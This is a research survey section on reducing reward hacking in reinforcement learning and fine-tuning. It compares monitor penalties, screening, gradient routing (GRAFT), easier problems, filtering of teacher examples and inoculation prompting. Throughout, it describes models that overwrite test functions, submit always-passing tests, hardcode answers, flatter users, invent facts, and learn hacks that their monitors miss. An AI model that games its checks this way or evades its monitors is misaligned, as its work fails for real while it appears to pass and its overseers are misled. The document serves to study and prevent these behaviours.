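The most detailed comparison is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) and a smaller benchmark the same researchers published in December 2025. Both used Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and medium and hard programming exercises from LeetCode. In the 2026 version, a correct program earns 3 points and any valid code earns another 0.5. Each update uses 16 attempts at each of 16 exercises.

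The exercises contain a loophole. The prompt names the function that will run the tests, and if the model's answer defines a function with that name, the model's version replaces the real tests. The researchers count an answer as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones.

The December 2025 benchmark ran each method three times, for 200 training steps each, with different random seeds. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Without intervention, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked in about 79% of its answers on the evaluation exercises. In another 14%, it solved the exercise properly but also replaced the tests.

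With a monitor that labelled every hack correctly, the final hacking rate was about 0% under penalties and 0.9% under screening. Both methods also produced agents that programmed better than those trained on the same exercises without the loophole. The researchers had not expected this and could not explain it.

The gap widened with imperfect monitors. The benchmark included artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy, a *probe* (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a language-model judge. Across all the monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run, with the same number of runs for each method. With the judge, two of the three screening runs ended in hacking.

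Screening harmed the model's programming slightly less than penalising did, by 2.3% for monitors of the same quality. This may be because of how each method treats correct attempts that are wrongly flagged. Suppose both attempts that earned 3 points in the worked group were correct, and the monitor flagged one of them. Screening would only waste that attempt, but a penalty would give it an advantage of −0.58, and training would push against all of its code because GRPO assigns one score to the whole attempt.

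Missed hacks have the opposite effect. Take a group of 16 with three correct answers, three ordinary failures and ten hacks, of which the monitor catches nine. Under a penalty of 3, the missed hack gets +1.73 and the other nine get −0.58 each, so the ten hacks total about −3.5. Under screening, the missed hack gets +0.87, with nothing to offset it because the nine caught hacks are dropped. It also makes up one in seven of the remaining attempts instead of one in sixteen. In one screening run from the benchmark, the monitor flagged more than half of all attempts, and the hacks it missed came to dominate the remaining attempts.

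### Why perfect labels were not enough

The 2026 study repeated the programming experiment with ten seeds and 400 steps per run. It counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers at any point in training, or if the model's success rate fell below half its starting level. By this standard, screening with perfect labels failed in four of the ten runs.

The earlier benchmark showed signs of this, with hacking slowly rising in some screening runs. But if screening fails 40% of the time, all three runs in a set will succeed about 22% of the time, so three seeds could easily have missed the problem. The new runs were also twice as long.

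Wong and colleagues trace the failures to the definition of a hack. The monitor removed every answer that replaced the tests, passed the replacement tests and failed the real ones. It kept answers that failed even their own replacement tests, and correct answers that also replaced the tests. In the failed run shown in detail, these two kinds made up most of the remaining attempts. Nothing in the update taught the model that replacing the tests was wrong, and the correct answers that did so earned full reward.

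A made-up group shows how screening can actively encourage the habit. Suppose that replacing the tests has no bearing on whether the model solves the exercise. Of 20 attempts, ten replace the tests and ten leave them alone, and two in each set are correct. The other eight attempts that replace the tests are successful hacks, and the other eight that leave them alone are ordinary failures. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that replace the tests gives the total push on that habit:

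| Intervention | Total push on replacing the tests |
|---|---|
| None | +8.2 |
| Screening the hacks | +2.8 |
| Penalty of 3 on the hacks | 0 |
| Penalty of 6 on the hacks | −5.3 |

Screening removes the eight attempts that replaced the tests and got the exercise wrong, but it keeps the eight wrong attempts that left the tests alone. Every remaining attempt that replaced the tests is therefore correct, compared with only a fifth of the others. This makes replacing the tests look like a good strategy, even though it doesn't help the model solve the exercise. Real groups would also contain some failed hacks, which would weaken the effect because they earn no points for correctness.

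The same problem is visible in the effective objective. Leaving aside the division by the spread, a penalty of size $c$ trains the model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - c\,\Pr(\text{flagged})$$

whereas screening trains it to increase

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{not flagged}\,]$$

The second quantity is the average reward among the attempts that the monitor lets through. It does not depend on how many attempts the monitor flags, so a model can score well on it while hacking most of the time. The unmonitored model from the December benchmark hacked in 79% of its answers and gave correct answers with replaced tests in another 14%. If a perfect monitor had dropped the hacks, at least two-thirds of the remaining answers would have been correct.

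One remedy is to flag more than the strict definition requires. If the monitor in the made-up group flagged every attempt that replaced the tests, including the correct ones, screening would leave only the ten other attempts, and training would neither encourage nor discourage the habit. Wong and colleagues therefore pair screening with a monitor that flags broadly, so that screening also removes many of the attempted hacks. The extra flags would count as errors in a test of the monitor's accuracy.

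### Using realistic monitors

Penalties worked less well in the 2026 study than in the first benchmark. The December probe had learned from examples of hacking on similar exercises, which a developer may not have for a new environment. The later study therefore trained its standard probe on unrelated examples of deception and gave its judge only a general description of reward hacking. When the researchers penalised attempts that either monitor flagged, most runs still ended in hacking. Artificial monitors that made random errors did as well or better, even when they were no more accurate at the start. A model can adapt to an imperfect monitor during training, and penalties and screening encourage this to different degrees. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a third way to use a monitor, which restricts the parameters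 that learn from flagged attempts.

Wong and colleagues varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct answer. They also compared a fixed penalty for every flagged attempt with one proportional to the monitor's score. Stronger interventions generally suppressed more hacking, and light or infrequent penalties did not suppress it at all. But with the largest proportional penalty, 40% of runs collapsed and the model stopped giving correct answers.

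They recommend screening instead of penalties when the monitor is a probe, but found no benefit from screening when it is a judge. They advise developers to set monitors to flag generously, use larger judges, and train probes on examples from the environment itself where that is practical. They also suggest choosing monitors that are robust and whose errors don't follow a pattern, because a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training.

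They tested this advice in two other environments. In the first, the model answers patients' medical questions. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis the patient suggested, so it learns to flatter the patient. A standard probe penalty did not reduce this. A version with screening, a lower threshold for flagging and easier questions cut the rate of hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered medical performance by only 1.2 points. A judge penalty with a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier questions worked about as well.

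In the second environment, the model writes short biographies, and the reward overweights detail, so the model learns to invent facts. The improved probe method, again with screening, reduced hacking by only 9 points. Screening had helped in the first environment, but in this one, removing either the screening or the easier examples made the method slightly more effective. The improved judge method reduced hacking by 86.2 points, suppressing it completely. Monitor quality seems to have mattered more in the biography task, where the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training.

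### Easier problems as a change of emphasis

Developers can also reduce hacking without a monitor, by changing which problems the model trains on. Wong and colleagues built three sets of 992 programming exercises and kept the reward and the final test the same. Before training, the model succeeded in 20% of its attempts on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. Without any monitor, all the runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easy set. When hacking appeared on the easy set, it started about 70 steps later on average. Among models that hacked, those trained on the easy set also kept more of their programming ability, by about four percentage points.

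To check whether easier problems had only delayed the hacking, the researchers extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps. Neither the hacking rate nor performance changed significantly.

GRPO's formula offers a likely explanation. Suppose a group of 16 attempts contains a single hack. The hack's advantage is +3.87 if none of the other attempts succeeds, +1.73 if three succeed, and +1.00 if seven succeed. The first hack on a problem that the model cannot solve is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly as the first hack on a problem that it solves about half the time. This is partly because GRPO divides by the spread, which, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, increases the advantages on questions that nearly every attempt gets right or nearly every attempt gets wrong.

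Difficulty also affects how well a penalty works. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90%-accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, a hack earns 0.8 points on average, including the half point for valid code. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 points if the model solves 35% of the problems, allowing for wrongful penalties. By the same arithmetic, the two are equal when the model solves 20%:

$$0.5 + 3p - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.2$$

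GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so even with this fairly accurate monitor, hacking would still earn more reward on average than an honest attempt on any problem the model solves less than a fifth of the time. Replacing such problems with easier ones removes the cases where the penalty is too small to discourage hacking. A developer could instead raise the penalty, but a larger penalty does more damage when the monitor flags an honest attempt.

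The researchers also tried a reward change with a similar purpose, giving partial credit for each test passed instead of rewarding only programs that passed every test. This raised the average reward in a group and so reduced the advantage of the earliest hacks. But hacking began only slightly later, a difference that was not statistically significant, and ended at almost the same level. In this environment, choosing easier problems helped more than giving partial credit on hard ones.

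Choosing easier problems, however, does not reduce the reward for hacking on hard ones. Adding the hard problems back later would restore the conditions in which every run hacked. Wong and colleagues recommend easier problems or a *curriculum*, which introduces problems in a planned order, but they did not test whether a model that starts on easy problems can move safely to hard ones.

### A score used as a filter or as a reward

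A monitor can also score every attempt instead of flagging some. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, compared two uses of such a score in training models to solve mathematics problems. A checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound solution. In a sample of 2,000 responses from one model before training, about 26% of those with correct answers contained flawed reasoning, according to a judge model. The researchers therefore used a *process reward model*, a separate model that scores each step of a solution.

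The reward-based method added the average step score to the reward for the final answer. The filtering method based the reward only on the final answer. The model wrote more attempts than were needed for training, and the algorithm chose which to learn from. Among the correct attempts, it kept those with the highest step scores. It also balanced correct and incorrect attempts as far as possible. For example, if the model wrote eight attempts, six of them correct, and the algorithm needed four, it would keep the two correct attempts with the highest step scores and both incorrect ones.

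One version of the filter ranked only the correct attempts and chose the incorrect ones at random. Another ranked both and kept the incorrect attempts with the lowest step scores. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO alone | Score added to reward | Filter on correct attempts | Filter on all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
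| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 49.9 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

For all three models, adding the score to the reward lowered accuracy, while using it to filter the correct attempts raised accuracy. Filtering takes more computing time because the model writes attempts that it never learns from, but it still performed better on the 7-billion-parameter model when Ye and colleagues compared the methods at equal computing time. A filter that chose at random was only slightly better than GRPO alone, so most of the benefit came from the step scores. The filter also reduced the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, though only from 8% with ordinary GRPO to 6%.

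This result favours emphasis more clearly than the hacking experiments do, perhaps because the two tasks differ. Ye and colleagues wanted the model to prefer sound solutions over lucky ones, and usually had several correct attempts to choose from. They also changed the reward by adding a bonus to every attempt, so errors in the step scores affected the whole group. In the hacking experiments, the developer wants to eliminate a specific behaviour that may already account for most of the reward. A filter can stop reinforcing that behaviour but cannot penalise it.

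### How far the results reach

Wong and colleagues tested only one model, which was small and answered without writing out its reasoning first. Larger models may hack in more sophisticated ways, and probes may be harder to train for them. The environments also had known loopholes and clear labels, whereas developers of commercial models face many kinds of hacks that are harder to define. No method in the study fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance, and the researchers say monitoring is no substitute for designing the environment carefully.

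Some evidence suggests that penalties can work in larger models. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal states and subtracts up to 10 points from the reward. In an experiment with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, 95.9% of the programs that passed the visible tests involved cheating under ordinary GRPO, compared with 4.0% with the penalty. The experiment had no screening runs, so it does not show whether the gap between screening and penalties grows or shrinks with model size.

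The results may also depend on the model family. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned models on some ways of cheating at programming problems and tested them on others. The cheating carried over to new problems much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models. In a model where hacking spreads more easily from one kind of exploit to another, the attempted hacks that screening leaves in the data could do more harm than they did in Qwen3-4B. Nobody appears to have compared dropping flagged attempts with penalising them on such a model.

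## Restricting which parameters learn from flagged attempts

Screening gives a flagged attempt a weight of zero throughout the network. *Gradient routing* lets the weight differ from one part of the network to another, so an attempt can train some parameters and leave others alone. The general update rule then needs a second index, for the part of the network:

$$\Delta\theta_k = \alpha \sum_i w_{i,k}\, g_{i,k}$$

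Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of experience $i$ in part $k$ of the model, and $g_{i,k}$ is its learning signal there. If the weight is the same in every part, this is ordinary reweighting. A developer can instead let only one part learn from flagged attempts and delete that part before deployment.

### Origins in a gridworld

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tried it on a small reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a 5-by-5 grid. In some episodes the designers can't identify the square the agent reached, and the agent can tell in advance which squares they can identify. When they rewarded it for finishing and punished it only for ghosts they could identify, it learned to avoid those ghosts and seek out the ghosts they couldn't identify.

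In one gradient routing experiment, the network had a module for diamonds, a module for ghosts, and a gate that chose between them. When the square could be identified as a diamond or a ghost, the episode updated only the matching module and the gate. All other episodes updated the whole network. Using the diamond module alone, the agent did about as well with 5% of squares identifiable as the alternative methods did with 30%.

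Unlabelled episodes mostly did not teach both modules to seek ghosts, although they could have. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. The features that one part of the network learns from labelled examples also help with similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other parts to learn from.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They routed the Spanish to a small part of the network but left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the model had learned only as much from its 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (pieces of text) as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000. This is a leakage of about 0.7%, compared with 100% by definition for data filtering. The leakage shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

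*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. These models have separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity, which a developer can switch on for trusted users. In a test with half the labels missing, the method isolated these subjects better than filtering did. The paper lists non-random label errors as an open question. Those errors matter most for reward hacking, because a monitor that cannot recognise one kind of hack will miss it every time.

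### How GRAFT divides the updates

Ward and colleagues took up this problem in October 2026 with GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning. They freeze the original model and add two equal sets of neurons to every layer, one to keep and one to delete after training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets together add about 0.7% to the number of parameters. Both are active while the model writes its attempts in the target environment, where the loophole is. The attempts then have these weights:

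| Attempt | Weight in the retained set | Weight in the removed set |
|---|---|---|
| Target environment, not flagged | 1 | 1 |
| Target environment, flagged | 0 | 2 |
| Anchor environment | 1 | Switched off |

The weight of 2 makes up for the weight of 0. If the 2 were a 1, the whole model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would in effect become part of the reward. Adam, the standard optimiser, would cancel much of the difference between the weights, because it divides each parameter's update by the usual size of that parameter's gradients. GRAFT therefore calculates that usual size as if every weight were 1.

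The monitor does not change the reward of any attempt in the target environment. Consider again the group with one correct answer and one hack, each earning 3 points, and two failures. GRAFT subtracts the average reward of the unflagged attempts and divides by the spread of all four. Multiplying the resulting advantages by the weights gives:

| Attempt | Screening | GRAFT, retained set | GRAFT, removed set |
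|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.41 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| Hack | No push | No push | +2.67 |
| Each failure | −0.71 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

The retained set gets nearly the same updates as it would under screening, but here the removed set keeps learning to hack and helps generate the next round of attempts.

The retained set must work alone after deployment, but the steps described so far don't train it to do so. The model therefore also attempts a separate set of similar tasks without the loophole, called the *anchor environment*, with the removed set switched off.

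### A monitor with a blind spot

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and Countdown-Code, an environment of arithmetic puzzles in which the model submits both its answer and the test that checks it. The model can cheat by submitting a test that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number must appear exactly once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. Ward and colleagues built a monitor that caught every always-passing test but none of the other hacks. After preliminary fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of its attempts. The anchor environment was ordinary LeetCode exercises, with 64 attempts for every 1,024 in the target environment.

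A penalty eliminated the tests that always pass, but the model learned to delete the rule about numbers instead, and did so in about 26% of its attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought this model wasn't hacking. The researchers picked the best baseline run using only the measurements such a developer would have, and it was a penalty run that hacked 28% of the time.

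With GRAFT, the model used hacks that the monitor could catch in up to 38% of its attempts while both sets of parameters were active. Deleting the set intended for removal reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%, averaged over eight training runs. Ward and colleagues report that the solve rate on puzzles where hacking is impossible rose by roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, but a table in their appendix shows a larger gain, from 60.2% to 79.2%.

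Each baseline had three runs. Without any intervention, the model hacked in most of its attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. When trained only in the anchor environment, the model did not learn to hack, but it barely improved at the puzzles. Two other methods encourage hacking during training and withdraw the encouragement afterwards, one through the prompt (*inoculation prompting*) and one by shifting the model's internal activations. Both resulted in more hacking and a lower solve rate than GRAFT.

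The most informative baseline added both sets of neurons and deleted one after training, but let every attempt update both. It solved as many puzzles as GRAFT but still hacked about 22% of the time, so the routing, not the deletion alone, removed the hacks.

GRAFT had less of a lead when only half of the prompts allowed hacking. In that setting, all the methods solved puzzles about equally well, and inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on hacking. The Qwen3-8B experiment had no screening baseline, so the only evidence comparing GRAFT with screening in reinforcement learning comes from much smaller models.

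### Six toy environments and a hybrid method

Those smaller tests used SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments. In one, the model answers questions about everyday objects and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also earns 0.1 points for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor catches every word except "indeed". Under a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently.

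Across the six environments, models trained with penalties or screening hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. The model trained with GRAFT never learned which hacks the monitor would miss. After the researchers deleted the removed set, it hacked less than models trained with any other method and did better at the tasks than before training, though often not as well as a model trained with a penalty.

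Ward and colleagues found it hard to design a useful separate anchor environment for such a weak model. Instead, they generated a fifth of the attempts with the retained set alone, in the same hackable environment, and deducted 2 points from the reward of any that were flagged. This made the method a hybrid, because the monitor also affected the reward of the configuration they would deploy. Without these attempts, task performance fell almost to zero in two environments and below the untrained model's in a third.

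The penalty does not seem essential for removing the hacks. In another test, the anchor attempts used only prompts that could not be hacked. The final models did not hack at all, even with 16 target attempts for each anchor attempt. But the anchor attempts may have caused the improvement at the tasks, so this test is weaker evidence about whether GRAFT helps a model learn.

GRAFT failed in two variations. The first was a sorting task in which the model could earn reward by copying the list unsorted. When the researchers removed an instruction that distinguished the hackable prompts, the model copied every list, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce. A penalty did slightly better because it made sorting more worthwhile relative to copying. In general, changing the emphasis on attempts cannot strengthen a behaviour that the model never tries.

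In the second, an addition task, the researchers swapped the words that the monitor could and could not detect, and the final model hacked about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm in two other environments. The researchers attribute this to the monitor, which still caught a substantial share of the hacks there.

### Training on recorded transcripts

GRAFT can also be used when a model imitates existing examples instead of learning from reward. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of other models working through programming tasks. Half of the transcripts contained reward hacking, and they labelled a random fifth of those. The labelled transcripts updated only the removed set of parameters. About 44% of the unlabelled transcripts also contained hacking.

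They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to exploit flaws in the grading. It never did, whereas the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered transcripts each hacked about 30% of the time. Without routing, the model hacked on about 80% of the tasks. GRAFT also matched the filtered model's rate of correct solutions.

This looks better than perfect filtering, but the model was disobeying an explicit instruction, which may not be what a developer wants. Without that instruction in the prompt, the advantage largely disappeared. With nearly every method, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run, and even zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

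### Why undetected hacks might disappear

Undetected hacks update the retained set at full weight, so it isn't obvious why GRAFT removes them. Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms:

- **Less exploration.** A model that already earns the reward with a detectable hack has little to gain from finding another. Penalties and screening take this easy option away. In the Qwen3-8B runs, the undetectable hacks never became common in the first place.
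- **Inoculation.** If the removed set already makes all kinds of hacking likely, an undetected hack is no surprise to the model, and the retained set has less to learn from it.
- **Absorption.** An undetected hack may mainly strengthen features that the removed set has already built.

The first mechanism cannot explain the results with recorded transcripts, where the model does not choose its own training data, or the results in toy environments where undetectable hacks kept appearing throughout training. The evidence for absorption is mixed. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the part of the network set aside for Spanish, but Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests on their toy environments.

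It is therefore hard to predict whether GRAFT would work with a new monitor. The monitors in the reinforcement-learning experiments were simple rules with blind spots that the researchers chose. None was a language-model judge, which developers might well use in practice. The researchers also selected environments in which penalties fail, and they did not measure how often penalties fail in real training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as limited to small models and simple monitors.

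### Switching the removed set back on

When a developer drops an attempt from training, the finished model contains no record of it. GRAFT produces a separate set of parameters that a researcher can switch back on to see what the model learned from the flagged attempts.

Ward and colleagues did this with the Countdown-Code models in a hackable version of LeetCode. The starting model hacked in 11.5% of its attempts, and the trained models hacked in 39.6% with the removed set switched on and 9.9% with it off. Their most common hack was writing the expected answers to the visible tests directly into the program, which is impossible in the arithmetic puzzles, so the removed set had learned something broader than the hack the monitor flagged.

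How much an inspector finds depends on the prompt. The researchers also tried five prompts that were less like the ones used in training. On four of them, the hacking rate with the set switched on stayed within about 2 percentage points of the starting model's, so an inspector who tried only those would have found almost nothing. Deleting the set also lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points on those four prompts. The set probably held some ordinary skill, since unflagged attempts train both sets.

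An inspector also cannot tell from the removed set what the retained set has learned. In the addition task with the swapped monitor, the final model hacked about 60% of the time after the deletion. The inspector would have to test the deployed model separately, using a check that can detect hacks the monitor misses.

Retraining offers another way to test how well a behaviour was localised. Shilov and colleagues routed biology articles to one part of a model trained on Wikipedia, deleted that part and then fine-tuned the model on biology. The model took 350 steps to catch up with one trained on everything, as did a model trained without articles on biology or related subjects. When the researchers instead tried to erase biology knowledge from a model after training, it caught up within 50 steps, which suggests the knowledge was still there.

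## Filtering fine-tuning examples

Screening and gradient routing act on attempts that a model makes during reinforcement learning. Developers can also select examples before that stage, when they train the model to imitate solutions that another model or a person has written. In this stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ one token at a time, by minimising

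$$-\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The formula contains no reward, so developers steer mainly by choosing the examples. A stronger model, the *teacher*, often writes the responses, and developers commonly filter them by outcome, keeping only those whose final answer passes an automatic check. This gives failed responses zero weight and every step of reasoning in a passing response full weight.

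### Cheats that pass the check

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied what happens when such a filter lets a few cheats through. They used the arithmetic puzzles on which Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT. The model has to combine numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the puzzle file and the test file. Training rewards any answer that passes the test the model returns. The researchers also recorded the true reward, which counts only solutions to the original puzzle, but did not train on it.

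OpenAI's o4-mini served as the teacher and wrote about 16,000 solutions. It occasionally cheated when it could not find an expression, for instance by rewriting the test so that it always passed. Filtering by outcome left 15,599 solutions, of which about 190 (1.2%) were cheats.

The filter barely changed the share of cheats, because o4-mini passed nearly every test. Filtering could do more harm with a weaker teacher, because on puzzles the teacher cannot solve, it discards every honest attempt and keeps only the cheats. If a teacher solves 30 puzzles in 100, cheats on one and fails the rest, filtering raises the share of cheats from 1% to more than 3%.

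Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning on models first fine-tuned on the 15,599 solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not cheated before, now reached peak cheating rates of 80 to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Their cheating rate had been almost zero just after fine-tuning, so a developer testing them then would have found little wrong.

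Reinforcement learning can amplify such a rare habit. As a rough calculation, suppose the fine-tuned model cheats in 1.2% of its attempts. With eight attempts per puzzle, about 9% of groups contain a cheat, or about three groups in a batch of 32 puzzles. If the other seven attempts in a group fail, GRPO gives the cheat an advantage of +2.65. If the model cheated only once in 10,000 attempts, a cheat would appear in only about one batch in 40.

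The examples may also have taught a particular way of cheating. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target to a number it could reach. But the models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause.

The tendency to cheat carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, where the models cheated in a different way, by writing the expected answers into their programs. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share containing cheats rose from 3% in the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 38% after both stages of training. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. A language model identified the cheats, and its labels agreed moderately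 to substantially with those of human annotators.

### The share of cheats and the models that resisted

Some models resisted. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To find out whether such models had simply seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of exactly 2,000 examples and replaced 5, 10 or 20% of the honest solutions with cheats. After reinforcement learning, three small models cheated at roughly these rates:

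| Model | 5% cheats in the examples | 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

Cheating also began later with the 5% set in all three models. The sets were the same size, so the share of cheats must explain the differences.

The share of cheats in the training data seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 cheats among 15,599 examples, but reached 80% after training on 100 cheats among 2,000. The smaller set also meant less fine-tuning overall, which may have contributed to the difference. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 data-poisoning study by Souly and colleagues, in which a roughly fixed number of bad examples was enough regardless of dataset size.

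The effect of fine-tuning also depends on how the model would have behaved without it. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, compared with 19% when it had first trained on 1,900 honest solutions and 100 cheats. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that a mostly honest dataset can reduce cheating in a model that would otherwise find the loophole by itself. The fixed-size test covered only models with 3 billion parameters, so it does not show whether a higher share of cheats would overcome the resistance of Llama 3.1 8B.

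### Removing the cheats and other remedies

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the table, true reward is the share of puzzles that the model really solves.

| Remedy | Cheating | True reward | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% in the final evaluation | Falls during training | Nothing |
| Prompt that forbids changing the test | Below 20% | Settles near 40% | A description of the cheat |
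| Stricter version of that prompt | Below 20% | Falls to zero | A description of the cheat |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none once the developer removes the instruction to cheat | Drops early, then partly recovers | A description of the cheat |
| Penalty of 0.25 to 0.75 points | Below 20%, with larger penalties working better | Recovers and keeps improving | A tampering detector for every training attempt |
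| Removing cheats before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78%, the highest | An exact check of every example, done once |

Removing examples of cheating worked best, although screening with perfect labels sometimes failed in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Unlike a model's new attempts, a fixed set of examples cannot change in response to the filter.

But filtering the examples removes only what the model would have learned from them. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat without seeing any examples of cheating, so filtering might not have stopped them. The researchers tested filtering only on a model that did not cheat under reinforcement learning alone.

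The penalties were small enough that a cheat still scored higher than an honest failure. In a group with four correct answers, one cheat and three failures, a penalty of 0.25 leaves the cheat with 0.75 points, above the group's average of 0.59, so training reinforces it. Raising the penalty to 0.75 drops the cheat to 0.25 points, below the new average of 0.53, so training discourages it. But if the other seven attempts all fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65 under either penalty, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. These penalties can therefore work only if the model already solves many of the puzzles.

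The cheats were easy to detect in this environment because passing without solving the puzzle requires editing a file, and comparing the files reveals the edit. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%. Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the examples when developers have the resources to check them all once, and using penalties otherwise.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

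*Inoculation prompting* keeps the bad examples in the data but changes their prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 on programs that gave the right answer only for the one test shown in the prompt. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for such a program, then left it out when they tested the model. The model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, it did better than before training, although every example was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the examples still taught it correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

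One explanation is the inoculation mechanism that Ward and colleagues suggest for GRAFT, except that here the instruction, not the removed set, makes the cheat unsurprising. The instruction would then act like a lower weight on the unwanted part of each example. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But the explanation is incomplete, because in the fifth case, the Qwen 2 experiment, the method worked even though no instruction made the model cheat before training.

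The method also reduced flattery in mathematics answers, toxic replies to online posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Small changes in wording could matter a lot. In the flattery experiment, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

Developers have to know which behaviour they want to prevent. Early tests by Wichers and colleagues also suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request. In Countdown-Code, the inoculated model cheated in almost every training attempt, so it had little practice solving puzzles, which may explain its lower true reward.

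Later prompts can bring the behaviour back. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues independently developed the same idea in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They studied models that become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out the misalignment after inoculation. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that puts an invented word for a quarantined setting into the training instructions. On tasks like those in training, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 under the ordinary prompt. Prompts that mentioned a sandbox, a simulation or a quarantine raised it to 0.38, 0.43 and 0.51 respectively.

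Some of the apparent benefit may also come from the model tying everything it learns to the training prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that rephrasing the instruction reduced this effect, and that more of both the desired and the unwanted behaviour then carried over to ordinary prompts.

### When every remaining solution is honest

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to misbehave during training. In 2025 another group of researchers did the reverse. They collected solutions under such an instruction, then removed it for training:

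1. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming exercises that each came with a wrong test, which only a program with a special case for that test could pass.
2. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It cheated in 28% of its attempts.
3. They sampled ten attempts per exercise, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats, which left 146 solutions.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the instruction.

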